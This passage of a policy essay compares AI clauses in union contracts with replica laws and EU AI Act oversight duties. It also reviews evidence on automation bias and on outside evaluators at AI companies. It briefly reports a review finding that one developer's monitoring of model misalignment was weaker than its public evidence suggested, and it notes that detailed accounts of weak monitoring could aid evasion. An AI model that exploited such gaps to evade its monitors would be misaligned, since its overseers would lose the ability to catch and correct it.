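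Staffing ratios therefore have some of the same effect as the pay-parity rule for writers. The hospital must employ the same number of nurses per patient whatever software it buys, so it saves less by using software in place of nurses' attention.

### Which creative clauses have a counterpart

| Term in a creative contract | Nearest counterpart in a hospital |
|---|---|
| 60 days' notice of new AI tools (Politico) | Notice of AI that monitors workers, with no fixed period (Kaiser) |
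| Consultation on the use of AI (directors) | National task force and unit-based teams (Kaiser) |
| Human oversight of AI used in newsgathering (Politico) | Human evaluation and the ability to intervene "as appropriate" (Kaiser) |
| No layoffs because of generative AI (Ziff Davis) | Protection against layoffs from technological change (Kaiser) |
| Pay that removes the saving from using AI (writers) | None, though staffing ratios reduce the saving (Allegheny General) |
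| Consent to a digital replica (actors) | None |
| Report on how the employer used a replica (game performers) | None |

Hospitals have had little need for the consent clause because they do not usually copy a particular nurse. That could change in telephone advice, where a hospital could train an automated voice on recordings of its staff.

The lack of a regular report matters more. A hospital could tell each unit-based team every month how often staff had departed from a tool's advice and what happened to those patients. Most of this information may already be in its medical records. The report would help show whether staff were exercising judgment, because if nobody rejects a tool's advice, either the advice is excellent or nobody is checking it.

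### Acting for a patient who has no seat

An actor who consents to a digital replica mostly gives up something of her own, but if a nurse gave up her right to override the software in return for a raise, her patients would bear most of the risk. A hospital contract should therefore not let individual nurses waive that right, even though the actors' contract sensibly leaves the choice about a replica to the actor.

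Nurses are good representatives for patients in many ways. They work beside patients, can recognize when someone is sick, and could lose their licenses for ignoring a sick patient. Participants in the Kaiser talks also raised patients' concerns, and worried that Black patients in particular had historical reasons to distrust how the organization might use their data. But the task force's ten core seats all go to labor and management. The task force may invite others, and could add two patients at almost no cost to Kaiser.

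Nurses' interests sometimes differ from those of patients. Software that let a hospital treat more people with fewer nurses might safely shorten waiting times, but the nurses' union would still have good reason to oppose it. A patient who wanted the software could not file a grievance or vote on the contract. Patients also could not make the hospital follow an oversight clause that the union had decided not to enforce.

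Nurses can also be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that software flags 100 patients in a month for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and 20 of them have it. Nurses dismiss 50 of the flags, including one for a septic patient. This spares 49 people unnecessary tests and antibiotics but delays treatment for one. The hospital then installs better software that flags only 25 patients, of whom 20 have sepsis. The nurses, who are used to false alarms, dismiss eight flags, including four for septic patients. They are as conscientious as before, but they now delay treatment for four patients and spare only four.

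As medical AI improves, an unlimited right to override it will become harder to defend as good for patients. A better clause would distinguish between asking for more care than the software recommends and asking for less. If the software rates a patient as low risk and Joan wants a doctor, she should be able to call one immediately, because a mistake would take up only some of the doctor's time. If the software flags sepsis and she wants to dismiss the flag, a second clinician should have to agree. Checking 50 dismissals a month at five minutes each would take just over four hours.

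The hospital should also record every override and its outcome, and promise not to use the record to discipline anyone who acted in good faith. Otherwise, nurses would learn to agree with the software whenever they were unsure. With that protection, the hospital could use the record to find out which tools staff should defer to more.

### Ontario's hospitals and the clause the union lost

Hospital workers in Ontario cannot legally strike. If they and their employers cannot agree on a new contract, the dispute goes to interest arbitration, in which a board writes the terms. The Ontario Public Service Employees Union asked a board to require hospitals to notify the union whenever they anticipated using AI. On August 17, 2026, the board refused, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026). The award covers 14,000 employees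 at 57 hospitals and runs until March 31, 2027.

The board saw no need to change the contract's article on technological change, which it considered broad enough to cover changes related to AI. The union lost on this point, but it can quote the board's reasoning if a hospital later argues that an AI tool is not a technological change. The old wording may therefore oblige Ontario hospitals to deal with the union, whereas unions in the United States worry that old wording about equipment will let employers introduce AI without bargaining.

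How much the union lost depends on what triggers the old article. Such clauses often apply only when new technology displaces workers or substantially alters their jobs. If this one has the same limit, a hospital could install software that advises technicians on which scans look urgent and have no obligation to the union under the article, as long as everyone kept the same job. The union's proposal would have covered that software, but also a spell checker that uses a language model. A narrower request, limited to AI that ranks patients or evaluates staff, would have been harder to dismiss as unnecessary.

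Interest arbitrators generally try to award what the parties would have agreed to themselves, and they hesitate to add new kinds of terms unless someone can show a need. This makes it hard to win protection against a harm that has not happened yet. Hollywood's writers had little more evidence of harm in 2023, but they could strike until the studios agreed and did not have to convince a neutral board.

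The Ontario union now brings contract language on AI to almost every negotiation in the province. Another union, the Canadian Union of Public Employees, wants AI systems to remain under human control and employers not to let AI alone make decisions about employees. It argues in its bargaining guide that no single AI clause can protect workers and that local unions should revise the whole contract over several rounds of negotiations.

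### How many workers have such clauses

In recent years, unions have represented about 11% of American workers and about 7% of those in the private sector. Some union contracts outside Hollywood and journalism also have AI terms. According to Allwork.Space, Microsoft must notify the union at the game company ZeniMax and bargain with it before introducing certain AI systems.

Many other contracts contain no relevant terms. Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026) surveyed union members in 2025, and about 38% reported at least one provision on software that manages or monitors workers. If that share holds for everyone a union represents, such provisions cover about 4% of American workers. The estimate is rough because members may misremember their contracts. It also counts a weak promise to inform the union the same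 as a ban, and it excludes clauses on other uses of AI, such as clinical software and digital replicas.

According to Equitable Growth, the survey found that members covered by such a provision tended to understand the tools better and were more likely to feel they had meaningful input. The provision may be the cause, but a strong union could both win the provision and keep its members better informed.

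The UC Berkeley Labor Center keeps the largest public collection of technology clauses, which its researcher Lisa Kresge compiled from more than 500 contracts. Kresge told the newsletter Technically that unions have bargained over technology for decades, but that recent agreements are more specific about how employers use particular systems. The collection includes notice requirements and limits on use, from contracts for workers as different as nurses and professional athletes.

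Kresge's inventory is much better as a source of wording than as a measure of how common each kind of clause is. Kresge gathered examples, so if notice clauses outnumbered bans five to one in the inventory, the ratio across American contracts could be very different. Equitable Growth confirms that nobody has comprehensive data on how many union members such contracts cover. To find out, researchers would have to read a random sample of contracts, including the many that do not mention AI.

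## Oversight duties in law compared with oversight duties in contracts

Most workers have no contract term on AI, so any protection has to come from legislation. State legislators have borrowed some of the creative unions' ideas, and the European Union has imposed human oversight duties that cover far more workplaces than any union contract. But these laws usually leave out the terms that cost employers the most, and workers often can't enforce the laws themselves.

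### Contract language that became law

California's AB 2602 applies to replica performances recorded from January 1, 2025, even if the performer signed the contract earlier. Perkins Coie, a law firm, explains that the bill responded to concerns from SAG-AFTRA and Hollywood performers that replicas would replace work they would otherwise do in person. Under the text in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 927*, a replica clause in an individual's contract is unenforceable if it meets all of these conditions:

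- It allows a replica to replace work that the person would otherwise have performed in person.
- It lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. A vague clause still survives if the uses are consistent with the contract and with the fundamental character of the original recording.
- The person had no lawyer who negotiated the replica rights and no union whose agreement expressly addresses replicas. If there was a lawyer, the contract must also state the commercial terms clearly, and the person must sign or initial them.

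The actors' 2023 contract uses the same phrase, "reasonably specific description". An earlier version of the bill would have required a clause to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses", according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it.

The conditions produce some odd results. Suppose Ruth, the background actor, works on a film whose producer has never signed a union contract. Her agreement lets the producer use her replica "in any project, forever". If she had no lawyer, the clause probably can't be enforced against her. But if a lawyer negotiated it and she initialed clear terms, the law doesn't protect her, however broad the clause is.

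A careful producer could also bind Ruth, even if she had no lawyer, by writing "crowd scenes in this film and its two sequels, including marches and riots". The union contract would bar the producer from getting her consent for the sequels when hiring her. AB 2602 writes the contract's description requirement into law but omits this rule, the notice period and the minimum pay, all of which limit what a performer can give away under pressure.

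The law changes little for SAG-AFTRA members because their agreement already addresses replicas. The law also sets no standard for how well a union's agreement must address them, so one weak sentence in an agreement might be enough to displace the law.

AB 2602 covers anyone who provides "personal or professional services", not only performers. If a California hospital trained an automated telephone voice on one of its nurses, she might be able to challenge a vague clause in her employment contract. Few nurses have a lawyer negotiate their voice rights, so she would be more likely than a film star to need the law.

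New York enacted a similar law in December 2024, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) called "substantially identical" to California's. Neither law imposes a fine or creates an agency to enforce it. A performer who defeats a clause has shown only that she never gave valid permission. To collect money, she would need another legal claim, such as one under the state's right of publicity.

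### New York's label for synthetic performers

New York also requires advertisers to "conspicuously disclose" that an ad contains a synthetic performer, an AI-generated person who resembles nobody in particular. The law took effect on June 9, 2026. Cooley's *New York Enacts ‘Synthetic Performer’ Disclosure Law for Advertisements* (2026) described it as the first state law of its kind. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, according to the New York State Senate (2025).

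The law applies to advertisers that have never dealt with a union, which the commercials contract cannot do. It also requires a label that informs viewers, though the label doesn't help the actor who might otherwise have had the part. The writers' disclosure clause doesn't require a label on the finished film.

The duty applies only if the advertiser has actual knowledge that the ad includes a synthetic performer, and the law does not specify the label's wording, placement or size, according to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026). The knowledge requirement repeats a flaw in the writers' contract, because it rewards an advertiser for not asking the agency that made the ad whether it used one.

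Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated "Synthetic Performers"* lists exemptions for audio-only ads and for AI that only translates a human performer's speech. Ads for films, television programs and video games are also exempt if they use the synthetic performer in the same way as the work they promote. A studio could therefore use a synthetic performer in both a film and its trailer without labeling the trailer.

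Actors replaced by synthetic performers probably cannot sue under New York's disclosure law. McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law* notes that the law does not expressly let private parties sue, which suggests that the state attorney general would enforce it. If each ad counts as a separate violation, an advertiser that ran ten without labels could owe $46,000. That would matter to a local furniture store but might be a minor expense for a national brand.

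### The NO FAKES Act

Congress has tried to go further with the NO FAKES Act, which would give everyone a federal right over their voice and visual likeness. People and companies would be liable for distributing an unauthorized replica. Platforms would also be liable if they hosted one knowing the person had not consented, according to S&P Global (2026). The bill exempts some replicas on First Amendment grounds.

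Legislators reintroduced the NO FAKES Act on May 20, 2026, the fourth version in about three years (Manatt, *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*). A SAG-AFTRA letter supporting it drew more than 16,000 signatures (Fuster, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*). The Senate Judiciary Committee then approved it unanimously on June 18 (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026, *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes*).

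On September 30, Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, blocked an attempt by Blackburn, a fellow Republican, to pass the bill on the Senate floor, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). One senator can do this when a sponsor seeks unanimous consent instead of a full debate and vote. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

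The bill would be most useful against companies that union contracts can't bind, such as a website that copies an actor's voice without ever having hired her. It would do much less about an employer that makes consent a condition of the job, and nothing about a Synthetic that doesn't resemble any real person.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes closer to a general duty of human oversight. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that employers use to hire, promote, monitor or dismiss people. Politico's report builder would not normally qualify, nor would software that generates a film scene.

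Article 14 applies to the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable its overseers to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it is malfunctioning;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
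- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

This is much more detailed than anything in the creative contracts, including Politico's. But "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for argument, much as "as appropriate" does in Kaiser's agreement with its unions. OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) finds it unclear how providers are supposed to satisfy the requirement.

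Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organization that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer would therefore break the law by assigning oversight to a clerk who was not allowed to override the system, even if the system had a good override button. The article does not mention time, though a clerk who had to clear 300 cases in a morning could argue that she lacked the necessary support.

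Employers must also tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. The Act does not require them to bargain and sets no minimum notice period, so an employer could apparently announce a new monitoring system and start using it the same day, unless national law or a collective agreement required more. The Act expressly allows collective agreements that are more favorable to workers.

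A company can avoid most of these duties if its system does not significantly influence the decision, for example because it only does preparatory work for a person. Employers will be tempted to describe ranking job applicants as preparation. The Act limits this tactic by treating a listed system as high-risk whenever it profiles people, as systems that score applicants usually do.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the systems employers use (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). For high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, they start in August 2028. The duties themselves have not changed. European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, updated in October, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

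In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments barely reduce the burden. Someone who wanted stricter rules could make the same complaint about the delay, because an override button introduced in 2028 won't help a worker whom a machine ranks badly in 2026.

The EU did not postpone the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since August 2, 2026. A publisher that uses AI to write text informing the public on matters of public interest must disclose this, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A European version of Politico's Live Summaries would have needed either a label or an editor's review. The rule is clever because publishers dislike the label, which gives them a reason to pay for the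 review.

### When a human's review is only symbolic

The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. An employer might expect to avoid this rule by having a manager click "approve". European courts have already had to decide when a person's involvement in an automated decision is real.

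In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder, as OnLabor explains. Bank staff had formally decided a loan application, but the court held that the real decision came earlier, when software generated the applicant's credit score. A decision can therefore count as automated if the person involved has no real influence on the result. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human review of decisions to deactivate drivers was merely symbolic.

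These rulings go further than the arbitrator's award against Politico, because Uber at least claimed that its staff had reviewed the decisions.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers platform work such as delivery riding, goes further. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. It requires platforms to devote enough staff to overseeing their automated systems and to give those staff authority to override decisions. It also protects them from dismissal and discipline for doing that job. Omar, the hospital worker who moves up callers against the software's advice, would benefit from the same protection, but the directive doesn't cover him because he is an American hospital employee.

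### Who can complain and what a breach costs

Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the rules will be able to complain to a national authority. The complainant does not need to belong to a union or show a personal loss. But the authority decides what to do next, and the government keeps any fine. A company that violates the duties in Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

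| Rule | Who can enforce it | What a breach can cost |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York replica laws | The performer, in court | The employer cannot enforce the clause |
| New York advertising law | Probably the attorney general | $1,000, then $5,000 for each later violation |
| EU AI Act oversight duties | National authorities, after a complaint or on their own initiative | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue |
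| Actors' consent to replicas | The union, in arbitration | Damages that the arbitrator sets |
| Politico's oversight clause | The union, in arbitration | No fixed amount, though Politico gave up both products |

The EU fines are far larger than anything in a union contract, but they deter a company only if it expects an authority to investigate. Italy's data protection authority did so in 2021, when it fined the delivery companies Foodinho and Deliveroo about €2.5 million each over systems that scored riders and allocated work. A union has fewer workplaces to watch and has members inside each of them, so it is more likely than a regulator to notice that nobody is reading a system's output.

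### Do human reviewers catch errors?

All these rules assume that a person who reviews an AI system's output will notice when it is wrong. Ben Green questioned this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight and argued from the available evidence that people could not do what the policies expected of them. He also thought the policies made faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid blame. He wanted agencies to have to show that their proposed oversight worked before they could adopt an algorithm.

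Much of Green's evidence concerns older, simpler software, such as risk scores for criminal defendants. Language models produce fluent explanations of their answers, which could make errors easier to spot or more convincing.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested this with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received sound advice, while the other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases.

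The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Because no group worked without AI, some of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. Still, these trained professionals were free to ignore the model, and they missed many of the planted errors.

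Hiring may be even harder to oversee. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among applicants for 16 kinds of job. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI that favored applicants of a particular race. Participants chose white and nonwhite applicants at similar rates when they saw no recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI was severely biased, they followed its recommendations about 90% of the time.

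The participants were not professional recruiters and had no real job to fill, so a company's own staff might do better. But the competing applicants were equally qualified, so choosing any one could look reasonable. The bias was visible only across many choices, so a manager who reviewed each recommendation carefully could approve all of them without noticing that the system had rejected nearly every Black applicant.

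AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, create a different problem because they can ask for permission so often. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. But someone who has approved the last 50 requests is unlikely to read the next one closely.

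Many users stop looking at individual requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for experienced users. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention. A rule requiring a click for every action would have pushed them back toward checking each step.

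### Clauses that supply only a reviewer

These findings count against clauses that require only a reviewer. Suppose a contract requires a manager to approve every rejection that a hiring system recommends, and she gets 300 a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, she has 96 seconds for each. If she sees only the system's summary, she is in the same position as the story editor screening scripts. If her boss also expects her to finish the queue, she can't overrule many recommendations, because overruling one takes longer to justify than approving it.

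More training would help less than the employer might hope, judging by the doctors in Pakistan. The manager would do better with fewer cases, the original applications, and a monthly report on whom the system rejected. She would also need to know that slowing the queue would not hurt her performance review. If an employer will not provide these things, the clause may be worse than no clause, because it can blame her when something goes wrong.

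An employer could test whether its reviewers catch errors by inserting known mistakes into their queues, just as airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into scans. If a reviewer missed 12 out of 20 mistakes, the company would have to reduce her workload or stop relying on her as a safeguard. None of the creative contracts requires such a test. It would probably improve oversight more than most of the wording that negotiators argue about, provided the contract stopped managers from using the results to punish reviewers.

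### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to negotiate oversight of themselves, with evaluators in the position that a union has in a labor contract. On October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

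OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Having several evaluators helps because a company would find it harder to dismiss the same criticism from four organizations. However, they could miss the most serious problem if it lies outside the agreed scope.

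Both arrangements give better access than most union contracts, because an evaluator working inside the company may find a problem that nobody thought to ask about. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why this access matters. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but after seeing examples that were not public, it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

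Readers learned METR's conclusion but could not check it against those examples. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of weak monitoring could help someone evade it. But each redaction should come with a short public description of what is missing, and someone outside the company should decide whether it was justified. Otherwise, the company can interpret "narrow" to allow redacting whatever embarrasses it.

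The comparison with bank examiners does not extend to remedies. An examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can publish its criticism, but neither company has given its evaluators power to delay a model or require a fix. The journalists at Politico had much less access but still got two products withdrawn, because the company had agreed in advance to let an arbitrator decide. An AI company could make a similar promise, such as not releasing a model until an arbitrator has ruled on whether the company kept its published safety commitments.

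### The case for extending bargaining by law

Advocates of collective bargaining argue that workers can best identify how AI affects their jobs, and that unions give them the power to act on what they know. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 30, 2026) makes this case and cites limits on surveillance and job displacement that unions have already won. The institute, a think tank allied with labor, wants Congress to pass the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union and penalize employers that break labor law. In a May webinar, the Economic Policy Institute (2026) argued that blaming AI for inequality diverted attention from employers' excessive power.

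The strongest evidence for extending bargaining is how few workers have it. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti calls Hollywood's screenwriters "the exception, not the rule" and cites Brookings research showing that the sectors most exposed to AI have disproportionately low unionization.

The PRO Act would also send stalled first contracts to arbitration, so new unions might not have to wait the 20 months that Politico's journalists did. But arbitration might not produce good AI clauses, because an American panel might be as reluctant to write new AI terms as the Ontario board was.

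A narrower reform would settle whether employers must bargain over AI. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, proposed making AI and new technology a mandatory subject of bargaining in a brief on state policy. States could do this for their own public employees, but federal law governs most private employers, so Congress or the NLRB would have to make the change for them. Employers would then have to negotiate before introducing a system, when workers can most easily change it.

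Both reforms leave out people whose workplaces never unionize. The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough, and favors agreements that cover a whole industry. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* also supports sectoral bargaining, along with industry standards boards, which are public bodies that set minimum terms for an industry. Either approach could bind competitors that have never signed a union contract.

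A law that only requires disclosure might be easier to pass, and it would help workers, who can hardly organize against a system they don't know about. In Britain, the think tank IPPR wants the law to require employers to tell employees how they use AI.

### Cost, delay and the people outside

Employers' most obvious objection is cost. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a European Commission estimate that compliance adds €23,850 to €40,400 to the cost of certain high-risk systems. A provider that sold a system to 100 employers could recover this by charging each about €240 to €400, while a company that built a tool for itself would bear the whole amount.

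Real review can easily cost more than the paperwork. If a person spends five minutes on each of 10,000 job applications a year, at a hypothetical labor cost of €40 an hour, the employer pays about €33,000 a year. Requiring a person to read everything could make a cheap and fairly accurate system pointless. That would be reasonable when a mistake could end someone's career, but silly for software that schedules meeting rooms.

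Delay also causes harm. A hospital that spends six months negotiating over software that detects sepsis may lose patients whom the software would have saved. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace* argues that stronger worker rights encourage companies to use AI in ways that complement their employees' skills, citing Deutsche Telekom in Germany as a case study. One large company's experience cannot show that the same would happen elsewhere, though Kaiser's unions made a similar argument about finding design flaws early. Fixed deadlines for bargaining would limit the harm from delay, and a safety tool could be used under close supervision while talks continued.

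The objection about outsiders is harder to answer. Only people who already have jobs vote on a contract, not those hoping to enter the industry. If a law extended the writers' pay rule to every American film, a first-time director with an AI draft and a budget under $5 million would have to pay a writer at least $61,990 to rework it, instead of $30,273. If she could not raise the difference, she might use the draft as it was, and the writer would get nothing. Established writers would lose little, because they would not have taken the job anyway.

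Sectoral bargaining would reduce the gap between union and nonunion workers, but the director and the people who want to see her film would still have no vote. This objection is much weaker against oversight duties than against pay rules. When an editor checks an AI-written article, readers benefit as well as journalists, and a job applicant benefits when a manager has the time and authority to overrule a faulty score. Legislators could therefore require real review in high-stakes decisions without setting the price of AI-assisted work in every industry.
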